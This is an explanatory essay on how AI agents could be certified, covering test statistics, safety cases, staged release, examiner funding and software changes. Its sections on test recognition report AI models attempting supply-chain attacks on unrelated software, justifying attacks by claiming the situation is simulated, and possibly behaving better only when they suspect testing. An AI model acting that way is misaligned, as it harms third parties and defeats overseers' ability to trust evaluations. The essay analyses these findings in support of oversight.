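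Road injuries are about 70 times as common as road deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that a fleet of self-driving cars injures people no more often than human drivers do. An examiner of agents could likewise test for a mild failure that happens often, such as opening a file without permission, and treat it as a warning of worse ones. This only works if the mild and severe failures have the same causes, and an agent that never opens a file without permission might still misread a decimal point in a prescription.

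According to the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the 275-million-mile figure means that nobody can show a driverless car is safe if their only evidence is miles driven without an accident. He says the figure assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. A developer with other good evidence could need fewer miles, although Littlewood and Strigini had found that combining several kinds of evidence helps only moderately.

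### Why the calculation is too kind to agents

The rule of three assumes independent tests. An examiner might collect 30 million results by running 30,000 situations 1,000 times each. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the repeats add no information and the examiner has only 30,000 independent tests. The limit is then one error in 10,000 actions. For the payments company, that means up to 1,000 serious errors a day instead of one.

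Real agents vary somewhat between runs, so the truth lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats of each situation and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 repeats and a ρ of only 0.1, 30 million tests are worth about 300,000, and the company could face 100 serious errors a day. Anthropic's review of its test records in July found this kind of clustering, since four of the six runs that reached real organisations came from one exercise.

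The tests must also resemble the agent's future work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on where it runs, and that nobody could reliably predict its performance in one setting from tests in another. An agent that did well on tidy English invoices could do badly at a company whose suppliers send photographs of handwritten ones. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges that its tests of sabotage by AI models cover only a limited number of scenarios.

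Criminals make this mismatch worse because they look for failures on purpose. Suppose an agent misreads a kind of invoice that turns up by chance once in a billion invoices. It would probably pass 30 million random tests, but a thief who discovers that kind of invoice can send it to every company that uses the agent. The failure rate on ordinary documents is therefore a poor measure of how much the thief could steal.

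Copies of an agent also share its faults. An average of one serious error a day could mean one mistake every day, which staff could correct, or 3,650 mistakes in one afternoon every ten years. The rule of three does not distinguish between these cases. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the US Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The switches shared a software fault, so one switch's failure set off failures in others.

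A company might add a second agent to check the first, but an input that is difficult for one program is more likely to be difficult for another. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with separately written programs in which using several versions helped much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. If two agents each failed once in 1,000 actions, independently, both would fail together once in a million actions. If the second agent instead missed half of the first one's errors, an error would get through once in 2,000 actions.

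### When a model recognises a test

A test result is less useful if the agent behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. This became a practical dispute after Claude Mythos 5, during a test in July 2026, tried to get malicious code into a software project unconnected with the test. UK AISI and Anthropic each investigated by running models in simulations of the original situation. They published their findings on 23 October, in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

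*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and newer Anthropic models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that the newer models did much better but disagree about how reassuring this is. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped and doubts that awareness of being tested explains the difference. UK AISI found that newer Anthropic models mention being tested far more often, so it can't tell whether they have become safer or only more cautious in tests.

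UK AISI's more cautious reading seems right for certification. Both explanations predict the same low attack rate in a simulation, but only better training would reliably make the agent safer once deployed. An earlier Anthropic simulation also showed an improvement, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That result also fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle the question.

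In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, reviewers who examined the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or whether it makes the behaviour better or worse.

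A model can behave worse because it believes that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often justified attacking people by arguing, invalidly, that they were part of a simulation. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for other companies' models.

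Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because an agent at work could mistake a real customer for a simulated one. It also means that a failed test is stronger evidence against approval than a passed test is for it. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulations before OpenAI released it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unauthorised attack activity from GPT-6 Astra than from two earlier OpenAI models. A certifier could reasonably delay an approval because of that result.

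The effect on the rule of three depends on which tests the agent recognises. Suppose it recognises a random 43% of them and behaves perfectly in those. The payments company's 30 million tests then count as about 17 million, and the limit rises from one serious error a day to about 1.8. But an unusual chance to do serious damage may look more like a test than an ordinary invoice does. If the agent recognises every dangerous test, no number of clean results would show how it behaves when the danger is real.

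An examiner could present the same situation in several versions, some more obviously artificial than others, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Consistent behaviour would be reassuring, though the agent might have recognised every version as a test. The examiner could also compare test results with records of the agent's real work, but those records exist only once the agent is in use.

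### Safety cases

Instead of relying on one number, a developer could set out its whole argument in a safety case. The agent with capped refunds, described earlier, makes a simple example. The developer claims that the agent cannot cost the company more than $5,000 a day through refunds. Three narrower claims support this:

- Every refund goes through the company's payment system.
- The payment system rejects refunds above $100 and stops after 50 a day.
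- The agent cannot change these limits.

The developer provides evidence for each claim, such as a list of the agent's permissions and the results of attempts to get around the limits. The examiner then looks for gaps and might find that the agent can also issue gift vouchers, which don't go through the payment system. A table of test scores would not reveal this, because nobody would have thought to test vouchers.

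Britain has long used safety cases for hazardous industries and extended them to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can be badly flawed. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they mostly collected documents that supported this view.

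Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the closest thing to a safety case for a frontier model. It divides the company's argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, into eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately flawed training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Taken alone, each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

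The combined claim is stronger than any of the four arguments alone, which is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. If a dangerous model had a 30% chance of being judged safe under each argument, and the errors were independent, it would have a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of being judged safe under all four. If one hidden problem caused all four to fail together, the chance would still be 30%. Undetected test awareness could be such a problem, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that it may be more common than the company believes.

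A safety case lets an examiner see which assumptions the approval depends on and challenge them one by one. It adds no evidence by itself, so it cannot replace 30 million missing tests. A certifier should probably require one anyway, along with a written attempt by someone outside the company to refute it. People paid to look for fire hazards might have produced a very different safety case for the Nimrod.

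### Proving limits on the surrounding software

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot, but it needs an exact statement of what the software must do. Nobody can write such a statement for "reply sensibly to suppliers", but "never send a refund above $100" is exact enough. A proof that the payment system enforces this limit would hold whatever the agent requested, even if a criminal had taken control of the agent.

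The developer has to plan for formal proof from the start. In *Design for Validation*, NASA researchers Johnson and Butler argue that such proof is practicable only if engineers design the system to allow it. For an agent, this could mean sending all payments through one small program with few functions. If the agent can move money in ten different ways, someone must prove that the limit holds for each one.

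Littlewood and Strigini object, more basically, that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and not to the system in the real world. The proof about refunds would remain correct if the agent used gift vouchers instead, and it would not show that the right customer received the money. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

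That has partly changed. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. Software of this kind can keep programs on one computer separate, so it could help stop an agent from reaching data outside its permissions. For harms that a company can prevent by blocking an action, such a proof is better evidence than any practical number of tests, but it does not help an agent choose the right drug from a list of permitted ones.

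### Staged release and Utah's prescribing pilots

A regulator can also let an agent start real work under close supervision and relax the supervision as the evidence grows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should depend more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Real use avoids two of the main weaknesses of tests, because the customers and documents are real and the agent is right to treat them as real.

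In October 2026, Utah started a one-year pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

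An older Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the physicians found no serious error in a stage, the rule of three would give the lowest upper limit that stage could put on the rate of serious errors.

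| Point in the pilot | Patients without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would allow in the next 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of first stage | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| Doctronic, end of first stage | 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| Nolla, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| Doctronic, end of second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

Utah would learn little about rare errors from 100 cases without a serious mistake. An AI that makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one, and a 61% chance of getting through 500. That evidence may be enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause a rash or leave spots untreated, but it would be far too weak for an agent that sets insulin doses.

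The Doctronic figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they cover so many drugs. If the 1,250 patients are spread evenly, there are only six or seven per drug. The AI could be wrong for a third of patients taking one drug and still have a reasonable chance of making no errors in a sample that small. Utah could learn more by starting with ten drugs and adding others as results came in.

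Who judges the results also matters. Doctronic's AI generally agreed with physicians during the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has since begun an independent review. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions may also read the 91st less carefully, so the number of clean cases may partly reflect the physician's trust in the AI.

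Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state in April with concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to TechTarget, the state pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription. These restrictions probably protect patients more than the early statistics do, because they rule out some of the worst errors. Serious risks remain, since renewing a drug that a patient should have stopped taking can also do harm.

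Staged release can in principle reach much stricter targets if the stages keep growing. Suppose an agent starts with 100 supervised cases and each later stage has twice as many cases as the one before. The total passes 30 million cases during the 19th stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if nothing else is known about the agent, it has roughly even odds of completing each new stage without a failure, so the risk increases gradually. With one stage a week, the process would take more than four months. Developers often replace a model within that time, and some of the evidence would then no longer apply.

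This method also depends on somebody noticing an error while few people are exposed to it. That is realistic for wrong refunds, which customers complain about, but less so for a drug that slowly damages the kidneys. The method gives no warning of a rare failure that causes a disaster the first time it happens. No combination of tests, arguments and supervised trials could currently show that an AI model meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A certifier could still approve an agent for work at a power station or in an intensive care unit, but only if simpler and more predictable equipment stops its mistakes from becoming catastrophic.

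## Who would examine agents and who would pay them

Somebody has to judge an agent's test results, safety case and supervised trials. The people who understand the agent best usually work for its developer, which wants it approved. An outside examiner has less reason to be lenient, but knows less about the system and may depend on the developer for fees and information.

### Four ways to organise examiners

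Regulators in other fields have organised examiners in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays the examiner | How the examiner gets information | Who can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiners | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees set by law | The law obliges the maker to supply it | The government |
| Delegation to the maker's staff | The maker | The examiner works inside the company | The employee, on the government's behalf |
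| Private examiner chosen by the maker | The maker, under a contract | The contract and the law set what the examiner sees | The examiner |
| Industry-funded body under public supervision | All companies in the field, through compulsory fees | The body's rules oblige members to supply it | The body, subject to a public regulator |

The FDA's own staff review new drugs. A company pays more than $4 million to apply, and these fees cover most of the cost of reviews. The law sets the fee, and the company owes it even if the FDA rejects the drug, so a reviewer gains nothing by approving it.

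The US aviation regulator delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees. They can see a design early and ask the engineer at the next desk about it, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides whether to promote them.

In the EU, a manufacturer of medical devices hires a notified body, an examiner that a member state has authorised. Notified bodies can employ specialists and serve many countries, but a manufacturer that dislikes one examiner's questions can hire another.

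The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers in the United States. It is a non-profit organisation funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). A broker cannot switch to a more lenient examiner, although brokers as a group may try to influence FINRA's rules.

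### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The original design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised this limit to about 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

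About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79. Some FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. In a later settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those training officials. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

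More independence might not have been enough, because a government engineer who assessed the weaker version of MCAS and never heard about the stronger one would also have approved the wrong design. An agent's developer could create the same problem by raising a refund limit from $100 to $400 after the examiner had finished.

The law Congress passed in December 2020 kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review critical design features itself before delegating them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but employees could still face retaliation.

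Cost helps explain why delegation continued. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

### The examiner that certified PIP

The French company PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as the notified body for its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and design documents. Its auditors made eight announced visits between November 1998 and November 2008, but never inspected the company's business records or tested an implant. PIP's staff hid its industrial silicone before each visit, and French government inspectors discovered it only after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

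A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate fully only once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

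Schmitt lost her case in Germany's highest civil court that year. In 2020 the same court allowed another claim to continue, holding that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. More than a decade after the scandal, examiners in the EU could therefore face different liability in different countries. The current EU rules are clearer about inspection and require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

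TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP, but this did little to protect patients because it saw only what PIP chose to show it. An agent developer could likewise send an examiner a carefully prepared version of its product. Surprise checks are cheaper for software than for implants because the examiner could open an ordinary customer account and repeat the tests there. This would not work for a model that the developer uses only internally.

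### What happens when the maker stops choosing

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence on how payment affects examiners. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

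| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Surprise re-checks used for supervision | No | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

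The ordinary fee was usually too low to pay for proper measurements, so some auditors probably skipped them. Under the reforms, auditors reported pollution readings 50–70% higher than those in ordinary audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, with most of the fall coming from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that those plants reacted because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. An accurate report on an agent would similarly do little good if no authority could act on it.

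The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, higher pay and re-checks each contributed. Agents would also be harder to audit than factory chimneys, because two honest examiners may disagree about a safety case, while a pollutant can simply be measured again. Re-checks would work best for test results, which another examiner can reproduce.

Gujarat already had several common safeguards before the reforms. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could bar those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. This is a reason for some suspicion of AI proposals that rely only on such safeguards.

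A voluntary privacy seal for websites failed in a different way. In the 2000s TRUSTe charged companies up to $7,999 a year for the seal and relied mainly on their own descriptions of their practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested sites for junk mail, harmful downloads and similar problems. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

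Economists call this adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from looking trustworthy, so they will seek a certificate if it is easy to get. Edelman found that the difference persisted when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also did not match TRUSTe's rules exactly, since a site could follow its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails.

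TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if this is true, a site can improve and still be worse than the average site without a seal. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it promised.

A stricter seal from BBBOnLine did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, though that number is too small to prove much. BBBOnLine had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and then closed the scheme to new applicants. Careful examiners of agents could have the same trouble competing with quick ones if customers can't tell their certificates apart.

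### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American body modelled on FINRA to test frontier models, the most capable of their time. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would test for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

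Industry would probably provide most of the money. Hassabis argues that the body he proposes needs a large budget to attract excellent staff and pay for computing. He told Axios that most board members should be independent and that he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy specialists respond that a FINRA-style body is reasonable, but they compare industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high marks to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. The specialists also warn that a board with a majority of public members can drift towards the industry's priorities as those members acquire conflicts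 of interest.

The comparison with credit ratings is only partly fair, because a bank could switch rating agencies while a developer would have only one standards body. But FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget. The fees should therefore be compulsory and fixed for several years, so that no developer could cut the body's funding in response to an unfavourable result.

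The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" means. Companies could then fund shared testing equipment. This would protect the requirements from the developers' influence, although examiners could still apply good requirements too leniently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a government agency like the FAA with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. Officials would then make the final decision, but this wouldn't settle who examines the models, since the FAA let Boeing do much of the examination of its own aircraft.

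The body Hassabis proposes would examine only part of what a certificate for agents needs to cover. It would exempt models below the frontier, and many agents that pay invoices or book appointments can run on them. Even for a frontier model, the body would not know which accounts and permissions each customer had given the model.

### Independent verification organisations

Under another design, the government would set safety goals and recognise several private examiners, called independent verification organisations. Each examiner would develop its own methods, and each developer would choose and pay an examiner. A developer that passed might receive some legal protection. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version called "regulatory markets", and the US non-profit Fathom promotes the current one. Several US bills use versions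 of this design.

Private examiners can pay higher salaries than a government agency. Competition rewards those that find cheaper or better tests, but it may also reward those that scrutinise agents less. In its basic form, the design closely resembles Gujarat's audit system before the reforms, in which the government recognised the auditors and the plants chose among them.

A regulator could keep the private examiners but assign them to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and re-check some of their work. An examiner with better methods would no longer win extra customers. To keep rewarding better methods, the regulator could give more assignments to examiners whose results hold up in re-checks, as auditors in the Gujarat experiment earned bonuses for accuracy.

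Buyers would also need to know how thorough an examination had been. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The paper comes from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. At level 1, which the group considers the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole.

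Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out significant deception. If certificates stated the level, readers would know how much the examiner had taken on trust. TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP would have ranked low on this scale.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits. They recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. AVERI may itself have a conflict of interest, because its donors include the certifier AIUC.

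### Examiners without a right to look

Outside examiners of AI mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. For example, OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to one week of July, which left out the forbidden internet access that its own team had noticed in late May. An air crash investigator would have been free to examine the events in May too.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that misbehaved in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, to approved partners. The institute had not been given access before the release, although similar US organisations had. Kelly (2026) reports this in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*. Anthropic had not explained by late October why it withheld access, according to Brinsa, who adds that the reason may not have been entirely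 the company's own.

Governments can also block access. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Washington has since dropped the request, according to an 11 October report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

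*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. A law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, which would give the institute power over a reluctant company. But if the US government forbade the company to share its model, Britain would have to either allow the agent to be sold untested or go without it.

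### How many examiners certification would need

Published budgets and staff numbers allow a rough estimate of the shortage. AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years and had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a report in Fortune. That is about $464,000 per person per year for all expenses. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the largest government body of its kind, had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025.

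Suppose examining an agent takes four people six weeks, the middle of the range Schellman gives for AIUC-1. That is 24 weeks of work. If checking the agent's updates takes as much work again, each agent needs 48 weeks of work, or roughly one examiner for a year.

| Agents under certification | Examiners needed | Yearly cost at AVERI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $46 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $464 million |
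| 10,000 | 10,000 | $4.6 billion |

If the institute's technical staff did nothing else, they could handle little more than 100 agents. Covering 1,000 would require about 900 more people, some of whom could come from organisations such as METR and private auditing firms. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. A booking agent with few permissions might take one person a week, while a medical agent could take a team many months. Automated testing would reduce the work, but somebody would still have to check the tests.

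Money alone would not quickly end the shortage of qualified examiners. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people who can test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource and increasingly work for private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute has nevertheless recruited strong technical staff on lower salaries, so some experts will accept less pay for public work. Security testers and software auditors could also retrain as examiners.

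The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that certification deadlines can slip if too few examiners are ready when a law takes effect. When the new rules began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had the required authorisation. The EU later gave their limited capacity as one reason for extending its deadlines.

### Combining independence with knowledge

A regulator could combine several arrangements. The developer's staff could run the large, routine tests, because they know the system and have the computing power. Outside examiners could repeat a random sample of those tests and add secret ones of their own. A public official could then decide whether to approve the agent, with a legal right to see any record and question any employee.

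This division of work would use the developer's knowledge without trusting its conclusions. It would fail if the developer hid a change that nobody thought to ask about, as happened with MCAS, so the developer would need a duty to report changes and face penalties for concealing them. The outside examiners should not depend on the developer for their next contract. The best evidence supports assigning examiners at random and paying them from a common fund, though it comes from factories.

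A private examiner chosen by the developer may be good enough for an agent that can lose at most a few thousand dollars, if a regulator re-checks some of the results. An agent that handles prescriptions or controls part of an electricity network justifies the more expensive arrangement. If 200 of 1,000 certified agents did such work, and each needed one outside examiner for a year, the common fund would have to raise about $93 million a year at AVERI's rate.

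## Keeping a certificate valid when the agent changes

An examiner can only judge an agent as it is during the examination. A month later, its developer may have replaced the model, or a customer may have connected it to another database, and the certificate would then apply to an agent that nobody had examined. But if every change cancelled the certificate, few agents would stay certified for a week. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars have had to decide which changes need a new approval.

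### Where the changes come from

Suppose a software company builds a customer-service agent on another firm's AI model, obtains a certificate for it and sells it to online shops. The company holds the certificate but controls only some of the things that can change how the agent behaves.

| What changes | Who controls it | How the certificate holder could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer | From the version number, if it is reliable |
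| Instructions | The certificate holder and the shop | By comparing them with the approved text |
| Memory gathered in use | Nobody directly, though the holder can limit or erase it | By reading what the agent has stored |
| Tools and permissions | The shop, within limits the holder sets | From the account settings |
| Outside services | The companies that run them | Often only after something goes wrong |
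| Users' behaviour | Nobody | From changes in the mix of requests |

Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while. The certificate holder can then postpone a change of weights, but it has no say in what the next version will be like.

The effects of an agent's memory are hard to predict, even though the memory itself is easy to inspect. For example, a customer might tell a shop's agent that regular customers don't have to return faulty goods. If the agent stores this as the shop's policy, it may apply it to everyone who writes in afterwards.

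The last two sources can make an agent perform worse even when the agent has not changed. A parcel carrier might start listing lost parcels as "held at depot", so the agent stops offering refunds for them. Or dishonest customers might discover that the agent accepts photographs of damaged goods as proof and start sending fake ones. A certificate holder that checked only its own software would miss both problems.

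### How other regulators treat changes

In US aviation, the approval procedure depends on the size of the change. A minor change has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that matter for safety, and needs only a simple approval. For a major change, the manufacturer can have its type certificate amended, while any other company needs a supplemental type certificate. A company that wants to fit satellite internet antennas to 737s, for example, first agrees with the FAA which rules apply. It then shows through analysis and tests that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, still comply. The FAA does not examine the engines again. Only a change so extensive that nearly the whole aircraft needs investigating requires a new type certificate.

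A similar certificate could cover a tool that one company adds to another company's agent, and would make clear who is responsible for the addition. But engineers can usually tell which parts of an aircraft an antenna affects, whereas a model uses the same weights for every answer. A new instruction about refunds could therefore also change how the agent handles complaints.

The FDA has a method designed for products that keep changing. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan, which states in advance which changes it may make without a new approval and how it must test each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. The plan has three parts. For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, they might be as follows:

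- The description of modifications says that the maker will retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect the images, retrain the software and test it on scans it has never processed, and what score it must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. Retraining might make the software worse on older scanners, for example, so the protocol must include tests on those too.

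The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under an earlier edition of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a maker with a change ready first checks whether the plan describes it, then follows the protocol. If the software passes, the maker records the result and releases the update without a new application. If it fails, the maker will probably need a new approval before releasing the change. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

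The method allows automatic updates, in which software changes the model without a person approving each step. But according to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft for devices in general said a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

That condition is a problem for agents. The maker of stroke software retrains its own model and knows what it is changing, whereas the company in the shop example buys its model and can say little about the next version except that it is a successor. Tests written for the old model may also miss new capabilities. For example, a successor might handle refunds perfectly but also be much better at getting around a blocked permission. A change plan therefore suits new instructions, retraining for a narrow task or the addition of a known tool better than it suits a new general-purpose model.

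Carmakers in the EU, Japan and elsewhere follow UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) on software updates. The authority approves the maker's update process separately from the vehicle. To get this approval, the maker documents the process, declares that it complies and demonstrates this to the authority. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years before it needs extending (Intecs Solutions, 2021). For every update, the maker must assess whether it affects the vehicle's existing approval or requires an extension, according to the software company itemis. A system's approved software configuration has an identification number, the RXSWIN, and the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions that number covers.

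Agents could use a similar number, a digital fingerprint that software computes from the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. Changing a single letter in any of these would produce a different fingerprint, so a shop or an inspector could see at once whether the agent in use was the certified one. The weakness of Regulation 156 is that the carmaker is the first to judge whether its own update matters, as Boeing was when it strengthened MCAS on the 737 MAX.

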